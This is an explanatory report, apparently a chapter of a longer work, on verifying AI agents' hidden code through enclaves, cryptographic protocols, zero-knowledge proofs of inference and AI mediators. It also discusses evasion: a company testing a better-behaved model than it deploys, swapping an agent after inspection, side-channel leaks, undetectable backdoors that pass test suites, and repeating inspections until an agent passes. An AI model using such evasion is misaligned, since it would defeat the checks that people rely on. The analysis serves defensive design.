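In the amanat protocol, one party has the secrets and the other asks the questions. When two rivals each have an agent, each rival both has secrets and asks questions, so several parts of the protocol stop working.

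An owner can no longer check outgoing messages by repeating the computation, because a verdict on two programs also depends on the rival's code. The owner can only require the server to send one of three fixed messages, at a fixed time, with random bits chosen beforehand. This limits a dishonest server to leaking about 1.6 bits per inspection. It could still use "yes" and "no" to answer some other question about the code.

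The signing key also becomes a problem. A customer who knows the key could only deceive itself with a forged certificate, but if two rivals shared a key, each could forge a "yes" to deceive the other. The server would need a separate key from each owner and would have to sign every verdict with both, so that each owner could rely on the signature made with their own key.

A seal that only reveals tampering lets a customer who finds it broken reject the verdict before relying on it, but it doesn't protect an owner's code from a rival that hosts the server. The rival could break the seal and copy the code, and discovering this afterwards wouldn't undo the theft.

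Finally, the original protocol achieves binding by having the customer take away and run the executable that the server compiled. Rivals can't exchange their agents this way, because each could rehearse against its executable copy of the other's agent.

Two servers would solve part of this. Each owner could host a server that the rival had set up, and that server would inspect only that owner's program. Each owner could then repeat the computation as before. The two servers could send signed results to a simple third machine, which would never see any code and would announce "yes" only if both programs passed. If an owner withheld a result, the machine would announce "no".

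This is enough for a condition on each program separately, such as cooperating after a "yes" and defecting after a "no". It can't establish how two secret programs would behave towards each other, because no machine ever holds both. It also leaves the problem of binding unsolved.

### How an enclave works

An enclave is a part of a computer chip that runs software and holds data out of reach of the machine's operator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains enclaves with the example of a customer who rents a computer from an untrustworthy cloud provider. The provider could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one requested and send back false results.

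The chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The software inside the enclave separately encrypts anything it writes to disk. A provider who inspects the memory or the disk should find only encrypted data.

Encryption doesn't help if the software inside the enclave gives the data away. If the operating system allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could sign in and change the program after everyone had approved it. The users therefore need to know exactly what the enclave is running, from the firmware that starts the machine to the application itself. Trask and colleagues describe three mechanisms for this:

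1. Measurement. Each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it. The chip signs the complete set of hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The signed statement is an attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.
2. Reproducible builds. A hash shows that the software is one particular file, but not what the file does. If the developers publish the source code and a build process that always produces the same file, bit for bit, anyone can rebuild it and see whether the hashes match. A single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution, provided that the compiler is not itself corrupt.
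3. Verification. Each user sends the enclave a new random number, which the attestation must include so that nobody can reuse an old one. The user checks the signature and every hash before sending any data. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup, so the user can encrypt the data for that enclave alone.

The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are secret, and nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept this because users have to trust the manufacturer's signature anyway. They add that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator can't vary them to target one victim.

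So far this protects one user from a cloud provider. To protect two users from each other, Trask and colleagues start from the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing what they own. One of them launches an enclave with a short open-source program. Both check the attestation, then send their bank balances. The program announces who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down.

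A code-inspecting mediator can work the same way, taking the agents' code instead of the bank balances and checking the agreed condition instead of making the comparison. Attestation also solves the amanat protocol's problem with signing keys. The key belongs to the chip, so neither rival knows it and both can verify its signatures.

### A model and a test that stay hidden from each other

The best real example so far is a pilot that Google DeepMind announced on August 27, 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The partners included the privacy software non-profit OpenMined, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the benchmark organisation MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

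The pilot addressed a standoff between AI companies and outside evaluators. If evaluators query a company's model in the usual way, the company can see their questions and might train later models on them. If the company gives evaluators the model instead, it risks losing control of the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

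AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and by then fairly old Google model, with safety questions that MLCommons had held in reserve and no model had ever processed. The questions covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The enclave for this test ran on Google's cloud, with Intel's memory encryption and a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Singapore's institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

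OpenMined's software, PySyft, coordinates such an evaluation in these steps:

1. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares questions and evaluation code.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise with.
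5. Both upload their secret material and their code, and can black out parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

The blacked-out code is the difficult part because each side has to approve something it can't read. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that any program can be broken down into operations too elementary to be trade secrets, such as adding two arrays of numbers. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden sections use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator then knows that the company's hidden code can't send the questions out of the enclave, even without knowing what the code computes.

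The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini's software used Google's own operations as well as open-source ones, and replacing Google's would have taken too much engineering. Trask and colleagues concede that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

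These shortcomings matter more because Google both owned the model and provided the cloud service. The usual argument for an enclave depends on the provider and the chip maker not conspiring against the user. Here the provider was the party AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. Isaac and colleagues state flatly that Google cannot see the evaluator's questions, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* makes the same claim. The technical report supports only the weaker conclusion that Google would have had to subvert its own software or services to see them.

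The partners published the method but no safety scores. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures.

In an earlier, much smaller trial in 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2, an old model whose weights are public, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The secure computation took just over a minute, according to MINT Research. The trial showed that the software worked, but neither side had a secret to lose. The US agency NIST has since announced joint research with OpenMined on evaluating AI systems when the models, data or benchmarks have to stay confidential (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*).

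### From hidden questions to hidden code

The 2026 pilot tested one organisation's model on another's hidden questions, rather than comparing two rivals' code. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves instead of having the enclave reach a verdict, so they learned far more than a yes or no.

Comparing code would be simpler in one respect because, unlike the evaluator in the pilot, neither owner would have to approve hidden code that controls the result. The mediator can be open source, and it reads each agent's code as data.

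It becomes harder if the mediator also runs the agents, because an owner might write an agent that attacks the mediator from inside. Even an agent that can't break anything could leak information through the verdict if it could read its rival's code during the inspection. Its owner could program it to fail whenever the rival's code contained a certain feature. If the rival's code was otherwise compliant, the verdict would reveal whether the feature was there. The mediator should therefore run each agent in its own sandbox, a closed-off area within the enclave, with no access to the other agent's code. If the agreed condition concerns how the agents play each other, they should exchange only the messages they would exchange in the real interaction.

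The extra computing is a minor cost. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, although this figure comes from NVIDIA's measurements in 2023 and not from the pilot. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, ran four models on H100 processors with and without the confidential mode:

| Model | Ordinary mode, seconds per sample | Confidential mode, seconds per sample | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
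| VGG16 (images) | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 5% |
| BERT-Base (text) | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 18% |
| Airavata (text) | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B (text) | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 1% |

The increase was smallest for the two slowest models, which most resemble modern agents. The times for VGG16 are so short that rounding could account for much of its measured increase.

Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. Size is also a limit, since their pilot fitted on one graphics processor and the largest models need many. Their next step is to extend the method to encrypted clusters. A mediator needs very little hardware just to read a short program, but much more to run two frontier models or use a language model as the inspector.

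### Binding the verdict to the agent that acts

No step in the pilot's procedure verifies that the weights in the enclave match those of the model that Google's customers use, so a company could submit an especially well-behaved version for testing. Two rivals testing each other's agents would face the same problem.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that makes this connection. It uses one enclave for the audit and another for later use of the model:

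1. The auditor and the model's owner each check the first enclave's attestation, then send it the audit and the model in encrypted form.
2. The enclave computes hashes of both and runs the audit in a sandbox, so that neither the audit code nor the model can interfere with the rest of the enclave. It produces a single overall result.
3. The enclave publishes an attestation that links the hash of the model and the hash of the audit to the result. This goes into a public log.
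4. The owner later loads the model into a second enclave to serve users. This enclave computes the model's hash again and stops if it differs from the one in the log.
5. With each answer, the user receives an attestation that links the model, the audit result, the user's prompt and the answer.

If a mediator used this method, the verdict would replace the audit result, and the other agent would replace the user. An owner who swapped the agent after inspection would have no valid attestation to show, and the other agent would treat the lack of one as a "no". Unlike the amanat protocol, the method doesn't require anyone to give their agent to a rival.

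The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into the available memory. The model produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Using ordinary processors therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, while the enclave roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with a confidential mode to cut the overhead to about five times the ordinary cost, and it could be far lower, judging by Rajore and colleagues' measurements.

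Auditing a compressed model in place of the full one creates a loophole. Schnabl and colleagues allow an owner to have the compressed model audited and then deploy the full one, after an enclave has certified that the compressed model was made from it. They treat the audit as a valid approximation. That may be reasonable for an honest owner, but a dishonest one could look for weights that misbehave only at full precision. Rivals should insist that the inspected file and the running file are identical.

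The hash has to cover the agent's prompt, settings and tools as well as its weights. Otherwise the owner could change them after the inspection.

Even then, an owner could run the inspected agent in an enclave for show and let another program make the real move. To prevent this, the enclave can create a signing key that never leaves it. The other side, or the platform where the agents meet, then accepts a move only if it is signed with that key. The attestation links the key to the inspected code, so no other program can act in its place.

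An enclave is also vulnerable to false inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between computational integrity, which means that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input, and data integrity, which means that outside information came from the stated source. An enclave that provides only the first would run an agent correctly even on a "yes" forged by the machine's operator. The agent should therefore check the mediator's signature before acting on a verdict. Any prices or clock readings the agent uses need similar protection.

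The simplest method of binding is to run the mediator and both agents in the same enclave. The mediator inspects the agents and then starts the copies it inspected, much as Reay's Gateway launches only what a Monitor has approved. This suits a single short interaction, such as one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is less practical for agents that work for months and receive regular updates, since every update requires a new inspection.

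### The host's off switch

Trask and colleagues write that the party hosting the enclave has one special privilege, the power to turn it off. Allen and colleagues list availability separately from integrity and confidentiality, and an enclave doesn't provide it. Blockchains, which many independent computers maintain together, are much harder to shut down but don't keep their contents secret unless someone adds that protection.

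In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a host gains little by using the off switch. If the host stops the inspection, there is no verdict, so both agents defect and both owners earn 0. If the host lets its own agent receive a "yes" but blocks the message to the other, its agent cooperates while the other defects, and the host loses 1. The loss depends on binding, because a host that could still change its agent would make it defect too.

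Outside the simple game, a host could benefit from delay. It could stall an inspection until a rival's offer expires, or shut down the enclave whenever it expects to fail the inspection.

If the mediator's tests involve chance, a host that can restart the enclave from an earlier state can repeat an inspection until its agent happens to pass. Schnabl and colleagues assume an attacker can perform such rollbacks, but their published protocols omit protection against replayed messages. The parties would need a count of attempts that the host can't reset, for example in a public log. They could also fix the mediator's random numbers in advance, as the amanat protocol does, so that inspecting the same code again gives the same result.

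### What the host can observe

A host that can't read the enclave's memory can still learn about the inspection through side channels, such as how long it takes, how much data goes in and out and, on some chips, which parts of memory the software uses. If the host can tell apart 1,000 running times, the timing alone can reveal up to ten bits of information, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no verdict.

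The parties can close this channel by having the mediator release its verdict at a fixed time, however early it finishes. The software also has to keep the processor's visible activity the same until then. Patterns of memory use are harder to hide, because the software has to access memory in the same way whatever the agents' code contains, which slows it down.

Schnabl and colleagues mention side channels only briefly, together with other known attacks on enclaves. They propose including the software version in the attestation so that users can refuse any version with a known flaw. This protects later inspections but doesn't help an owner whose code has already leaked.

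### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

Trask and colleagues argue that the provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. Physical attacks that university researchers published in autumn 2025 undermine this claim. In these attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, someone with access to a server places a small device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost about $1,000 at most. Together, the attacks exposed data in enclaves on Intel and AMD processors and recovered keys that the chips use to sign attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent such physical attacks.

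A provider could therefore break an enclave without the chip maker's help. A few months before these attacks, Schnabl and colleagues had relied on memory encryption to stop an attacker with physical access.

A stolen signing key does more damage than a leak from one machine. A cheat could buy a server, extract its key and use it to sign an attestation for an enclave that doesn't exist. The rival would check the signature, find that it came from a genuine chip and send its code to the cheat. Guarding the real mediator's machine doesn't prevent this, so the parties also have to agree beforehand which individual chips they will accept and make sure those chips stay guarded.

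This brings back the amanat protocol's hosting problem. For code worth far more than $1,000, the parties still need a locked room and a host that neither of them controls, even though memory encryption was meant to make it safe to use a machine in a stranger's building. An enclave is still useful there because it protects the code from the host's software and from staff without physical access. The host then only needs to guard the hardware, as in the amanat protocol's second arrangement.

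### Relying on more than one chip maker

The chip maker can defeat the scheme, because it can vouch for a false key or design a weakness into the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same inspection on chips from different vendors and letting each party decide which attestation to trust. They acknowledge that this makes the results more reliable but the secrets less safe, since one broken enclave is enough to leak everything.

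Suppose two platforms from different vendors each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised, and the parties accept a "yes" only if both platforms report it. An attacker would have to compromise both to forge a "yes", which has a 0.25% chance of happening. But the code leaks if either is compromised, and the chance of that is almost 10%, compared with 5% for a single platform. A second platform therefore helps owners who mainly fear a false "yes" but hurts those who mainly fear theft of their code.

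Owners can also limit what a thief could steal. If a small outer program makes the agent's final move, and the agreed condition concerns only that move, the mediator needs to see only the outer program. The owner still has to ensure that this program actually makes the move, but the network's weights never have to enter the shared machine. Someone who broke into the enclave would get only a few lines of code that the owner could safely have made public.

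## Replacing the mediator with cryptography

With an enclave, both owners still depend on the chip maker and whoever guards the machine. They can avoid this dependence by computing the verdict themselves, exchanging messages under a fixed protocol while each program stays on its owner's computer.

### Computing with hidden inputs

Trask and colleagues compare two millionaires' wealth in an enclave. Andrew Yao, who posed this problem in 1982, showed that the millionaires can make the comparison just by exchanging messages. The general technique is called secure multi-party computation. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) defines its goal as each party learning the value of an agreed function of everyone's private inputs, and nothing more about those inputs than that value reveals.

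One method splits every secret into random shares. Suppose the agreed condition is that two trading agents' spending limits total at most 100. The first owner's limit is 40 and the second's is 35. The owners do all arithmetic modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits of any result.

1. The first owner picks a random number, say 731, sends it to the second owner and keeps 309, because 731 + 309 = 1,040, which leaves 40.
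2. The second owner picks 512, sends it to the first and keeps 523, because 512 + 523 = 1,035, which leaves 35.
3. Each owner adds the two shares they now hold. The first gets 821 and the second gets 254.

These are shares of the combined limit, since 821 + 254 leaves 75. So far each owner has received only a random number, which tells them nothing. If they revealed the sum, each could subtract their own limit and find the other's, so they keep it in shares and compare it with 100. The comparison needs multiplications as well as additions, and each multiplication of two shared numbers takes another exchange of messages. At the end they send each other only their shares of the verdict.

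Additions and multiplications can express any computation of fixed length, so the owners could in principle use this method to run any mediator that works within a time limit. In practice, the messages account for a large part of the overhead, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). The simple version above also assumes that both owners follow the instructions. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) explains that stronger protocols withstand parties who deviate in any way they like.

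Cryptographers judge these protocols against an ideal. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi et al., 2021) describes it as a trusted third party that takes both inputs, does the computation and gives each participant its output. A real protocol is secure if cheats can achieve nothing with it that they couldn't achieve with the ideal party. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) expresses this with two functions. The first uses only the cheats' true inputs to produce the false inputs they might submit, and the second uses only their own inputs and the ideal party's result to produce whatever they can report afterwards. If a protocol leaked anything else, cheats could report something that no such function could produce.

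The ideal party would accept a false input and answer a question like "Is the weak point in the north?", so a secure protocol permits both.

### Proving one property of hidden code

If the agreed condition concerns each program separately, the owners don't have to compute anything together. Each can give the other a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It works in four steps:

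1. The owner commits to the code by publishing a hash of the code combined with a long random number. The random number stops a rival from guessing a short program and testing the guess. The owner can't later find different code with the same hash.
2. The owners agree on a public checking program that accepts code if it meets the condition.
3. The owner runs the check in private and produces a proof of the statement "I know code that matches this hash and that the check accepts."
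4. The rival verifies the proof without seeing the code.

Many modern systems write every step of the check as numbers and encode those numbers in a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + x + 5. The verifier asks for the polynomial's value at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the point comes from a range with far more than d values, an owner who altered even one step will almost certainly give a wrong answer. To keep the code secret, the owner mixes in random terms that make the few answers look random. Arms-control researchers have adapted the idea of zero-knowledge proofs to nuclear warheads.

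One owner has to prove first, so the rival learns that the first program complies before disclosing anything. With binding, this is harmless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent defects if it receives no proof in return.

### Conversation in place of a mediator

Game theorists have asked whether players can, just by talking to each other, reproduce what a mediator does when it collects private reports and gives private advice. Abraham and colleagues show that the answer depends on n, the number of players; k, the maximum number who may collude to raise their own payoffs; and t, the maximum number who may do anything at all, through malice, faults or aims that nobody else knows.

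| Number of players | What else they need | Result | Fewest players if k = 1, t = 0 | Fewest if k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | Exact, in a limited number of rounds | 4 | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | A punishment and known payoffs | Exact, with no limit on rounds | 3 | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | A way to broadcast to everyone | Approximate | 3 | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | Approximate | 2 | 5 |
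| n > k + t | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | Approximate | 2 | 3 |

"Approximate" means that a player can gain at most a small amount ε, chosen by the designers, by deviating. The first four thresholds are tight. At or below each one, some equilibria with a mediator are impossible to reproduce under the stated conditions, although others may be reproducible.

A punishment is a way for the remaining players to hold deviators below their equilibrium payoff, whatever the deviators do. The threat of punishment matters because a player may learn its own advice from the conversation and then fall silent before the others have learned theirs. The threat works only if the conversation has no fixed last round. For three players, Abraham and colleagues prove that the number of rounds cannot in general be limited, because at some point before the limit the punishment would stop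 deterring anyone.

Slow networks make the mediator harder to replace, since players can't tell whether another player is silent or its message is delayed. Geffner and Halpern prove that if messages can take arbitrarily long, the threshold is n > 4(k + t), so guarding against a single deviator takes at least five players.

Two rivals are too few for the first three rows, so they have to rely on cryptography and tolerate a small error, which is enough for some games. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed in 2000 how two players can draw a pair of actions from an agreed distribution so that each learns only its own. In the example of the two negotiating agents that could each insist or yield, one agent might learn its action first and quit. The other can then insist, which holds the quitter to at most 1. An agent therefore never gains by quitting, because staying would have earned it 5 if its action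 was "insist" and 2.5 on average if it was "yield".

Abraham and colleagues also consider whether replacing the mediator is worth the trouble, since three companies that want to negotiate could hire an auditing firm. They argue that groups on the internet form and change too quickly to find a firm they all trust. They concede that the players still have to trust something, such as the directory of public keys.

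### Why a verdict between two parties is hard to share fairly

An owner might want the information in a verdict more than the bargain it supports. Suppose two agents each run on one of two base models, X or Y, and the agreed condition is that both use the same one. Each owner knows their own model, so the verdict tells them which model the other uses. Both follow the protocol until each holds one share of the verdict and only has to send it to the other. The owner who receives a share first can combine it with their own, learn the rival's model from the verdict and send nothing back, so that the rival learns nothing.

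Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can remove this advantage completely. His theorem is about two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages, but it also applies to the example. If both owners entered X or Y at random, the answer to "same model?" would be yes half the time, and neither owner could influence it alone. A perfectly fair protocol for this verdict would therefore provide a perfectly fair coin toss, which the theorem rules out.

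The proof considers the backup result that each side needs at every stage in case the other quits. Before the first message the two backups are independent, so with a fair coin they agree half the time, and at the end they always agree. If the protocol has r rounds with one message each way, the probability of agreement rises by one half over 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by 1/(4r) or more. The receiver of that message has a better-informed backup than the sender. By using that backup to decide whether to quit, the receiver can bias the sender's result by an amount on the order of 1/r, which more rounds reduce but never eliminate.

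With binding, the bargain in the Prisoner's Dilemma still holds, but the honest side loses the secret. The bargain holds because an owner who withholds a "yes" loses 1, as does a host that blocks a message from its enclave.

Even that loss is avoidable for some verdicts. Gordon, Hazay, Katz and Lindell showed in 2008 that two parties can compute certain functions with complete fairness, including "Do both inputs pass?" and the millionaires' comparison over a limited range of values. Neither of these can be used as a coin toss, as "Are they the same?" can. Owners who can choose their condition should therefore ask whether both programs meet a standard rather than whether they match.

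### Reducing the advantage of quitting

When the owners need a condition that Cleve's theorem covers, they can release the verdict gradually. They encrypt it and take turns revealing the key one bit at a time, with a proof that each bit is correct. If one owner quits when the other still lacks 40 bits, the quitter has to search about 2³⁹ keys and the other about 2⁴⁰. Both can finish the search in similar time unless one has a much more powerful computer.

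Another approach hides the real verdict among decoys. In each round the owners reconstruct a value that is the real verdict with probability q, and each has to decide whether to send their share before finding out. Say that an owner who withholds it gains G if the round was real, but otherwise loses a bargain worth B. Quitting does not pay if

qG ≤ (1 − q)B.

The largest q that satisfies this is B/(B + G), so the protocol takes at least 1 + G/B rounds on average. If the bargain is worth 2, a secret worth 1 to the quitter requires 1.5 rounds on average, and a secret worth 100 requires 51. The designers therefore need to know roughly what the secret is worth. Abraham and colleagues prove that, with two players, the expected running time of a protocol that replaces a mediator must in general depend on the payoffs, even if the players have a punishment available.

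The owners could also each pay a deposit of at least G and forfeit it if they quit. Whoever holds the deposits has to know who quit. Each owner can accuse the other of silence, so their messages would have to pass through a public log or a blockchain. Lycklama and colleagues require their protocol for auditing machine-learning systems to identify anyone who aborts, because otherwise a party could block an audit without consequences. A broken connection looks the same as quitting, so an honest owner can lose a deposit by accident.

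Finally, the owners can name a third party and call on it only if someone quits. Asokan, Schunter and Waidner proposed this for fair exchange in 1997. Adapted to a verdict, it works as follows:

1. Each owner gives the other a copy of their share of the verdict, encrypted so that only the third party can open it, with a zero-knowledge proof that the copy is correct.
2. They exchange the shares directly. If both arrive, the third party never hears about the matter.
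3. If one owner goes silent, the other sends the encrypted copy to the third party, together with their own share.
4. The third party opens the copy for the owner who complained and makes that owner's share available to the silent one.

This third party needs much less trust than a mediator that reads code. If corrupt, it could help a cheating side learn the verdict without the other side learning it, but it never receives either program and cannot change the result.

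### The cost of proofs about neural networks

Nearly all recent measurements are for proofs that a committed network produced a particular output from a particular input. *ZKTorch* (2025) cut the proving time for GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, to a sixth of what an earlier system needed on the same hardware. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) proved a tiny network's output on a laptop about 17 times as fast as an older tool. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for three sizes of GPT-2 on ordinary processors, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

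Two systems from November 2026 handle far larger models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced one of them, FlashProve, and *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) gives its main figures. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the other.

| Source | Model | Parameters | Length | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
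| *Jolt Atlas* | nanoGPT | 0.25 million | One run | 14 s |
| *ZKTorch* | GPT-2 | 117 million | One run | 599 s |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | One run | 388 s |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| Constantin | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s |

The hardware differs from row to row, and the last figure is an average over requests that FlashProve handled in batches. Even so, proving is clearly getting faster. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

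FlashProve hides the weights, and anyone can check its proofs in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing them takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. Solberg points out that by default each proof covers only the one token that follows the 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

Solberg's system proves the whole reply at 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A false proof passes with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³. However, these proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Both systems have far more overhead than an enclave.

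Both systems prove statements about a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results vary slightly with the hardware and the order of operations. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof doesn't cover the model a company actually serves. Two rivals can avoid this problem by agreeing to deploy the whole-number versions as their agents.

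Song's own system leaves the served model unchanged and checks a random sample of its computations. By default, just under half of the computation or of the generated tokens can be wrong with no guarantee of detection. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. A customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model might accept such a limit, but two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma can't, because a cheat only has to change the one token that decides between cooperating and defecting.

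### Which conditions are within reach

Checking whether two files are identical is easy, since the owners only have to compare two hashes by secure computation. It should also be easy to prove that a small outer program cooperates after a "yes" and defects after a "no", because running it on both verdicts takes far less computation than running the network that *Jolt Atlas* proved in 14 seconds on a laptop.

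Zero-knowledge proofs also allow formal verification without revealing how the agent works. The formal proof itself would reveal this, but the owner can keep it private and prove in zero knowledge that it is valid for the committed code. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh built such a system for the proof language Lean in 2024.

Test suites are affordable if the tests are public. Treutlein and colleagues' audit used about 2,100 conversations. If each ran to 4,096 tokens, Solberg's system would need about 54 hours on one GPU and cost about $134, but the weights would leak during the tenth such audit. The proof would also have to cover the grading, unless the owner would show the agent's answers.

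Secret tests are much harder, because the owner has to run the agent on the questions to produce the proof, and therefore sees them. To keep the questions hidden, the two sides would have to run the network by secure multi-party computation, exchanging messages for every multiplication of shared numbers. Segal and colleagues suggest a compromise for testing whether a model treats groups of people equally, in which the owner knows the basic test set but the tester alters it at random before use.

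Proving how an owner trained an agent would help against the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described. For models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates that each 512-token challenge takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, after an initial commitment to the weights. Modern models train on trillions of tokens, so proofs this slow can only be spot checks. A condition such as "has no hostile goals" can't be proved with any amount of computation, because nobody can write it as a circuit.

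### From committed code to running code

A proof can be valid even if the condition it proves is badly chosen. An owner could prove that an agent passed 2,100 tests even if its network contained a backdoor that none of the tests triggered. The rival could not notice anything else suspicious, because the proof reveals only that the condition holds.

The owner might also commit to one program and run another. In Segal and colleagues' scheme, a regulator signs a hash of the model it has tested, and customers later accept an answer only if the protocol confirms that a model with the same hash produced it. Two agents could similarly require each other to prove that the committed code produced each move. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, states that it is technically tractable with current methods to prove which version of a model is running.

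If an agent makes random choices, its owner could run it repeatedly until it produced the move they wanted, and then prove that run. Solberg prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a value the rival supplies, so each request has only one valid answer. The rival can demand these proofs only for moves that reach it through the agreed channel, so the owner can still run a second, uncommitted agent that acts against the rival somewhere else.

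## An AI model as the mediator

Every method so far can check only conditions that someone can write as a program or a circuit. The agents' owners may care more about other conditions, such as whether an agent negotiates in good faith or whether its prompt encourages it to mislead the other side. A language model can judge these by reading the prompt and the source code, much as a human expert would. Unlike an expert, it can work inside a sealed machine that erases everything it has read.

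Cryptographic methods are still too slow to run such a model on hidden code. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a secure multi-party computation system that takes about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. Proposals for an AI mediator therefore usually put the model in an enclave.

### Trusted Capable Model Environments

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, gave the idea its most detailed form. They argue that a capable model can be the trusted third party that cryptographers usually try to do without, and call the setting in which it works a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on four things beforehand. For the millionaires' problem, these could be:

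1. The model, such as Google's open model Gemma.
2. The prompt, which tells the model to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise.
3. The input limits. A and B must be 32-bit whole numbers.
4. The output limits. Only the words "first" and "second" may leave.

A code-inspecting mediator would receive a prompt containing the agreed condition, take the two agents' code as input, and be permitted to output only one of the three verdicts.

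The environment also needs three properties. First, the model must be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one use to the next. This prevents it from leaking an owner's code later or treating an owner differently because of earlier dealings. Second, fixed rules must control what information enters and leaves, and users must be able to verify that the environment follows them. Third, the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task.

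In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered all three properties only partly achievable. Enclaves can supply much of the first two, but they noted that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 graphics processors do not protect data in their own memory as enclaves on ordinary processors do. An operator would have to physically isolate the machine and switch it off and on to clear its memory.

The main difference from cryptography is that an AI mediator's guarantees rest on evidence about how a particular model behaves, not on mathematical assumptions. The computation required depends on running the model rather than on the size of a circuit, so the mediator can handle questions for which nobody could build a circuit. For small, well-defined questions such as the millionaires' problem, cryptography is likely to need less computation and be safer. Shumailov and colleagues concede that the lack of a mathematical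 guarantee is partly permanent, because a question in ordinary language may not correspond to any exact function, and without one nobody can prove that an answer is correct.

Two of their proposed uses come close to inspecting an agent. In one, a regulator and a company agree on a model that reads the company's code and database and reports only whether the company stores private user data dangerously. In the other, a public model checks the secret parts of a program that is about to run in an enclave, and gives users what the researchers call a "soft guarantee" about code they can't see. Such a check could help with the blacked-out code in Google DeepMind's pilot, where each side had to approve code it could not read.

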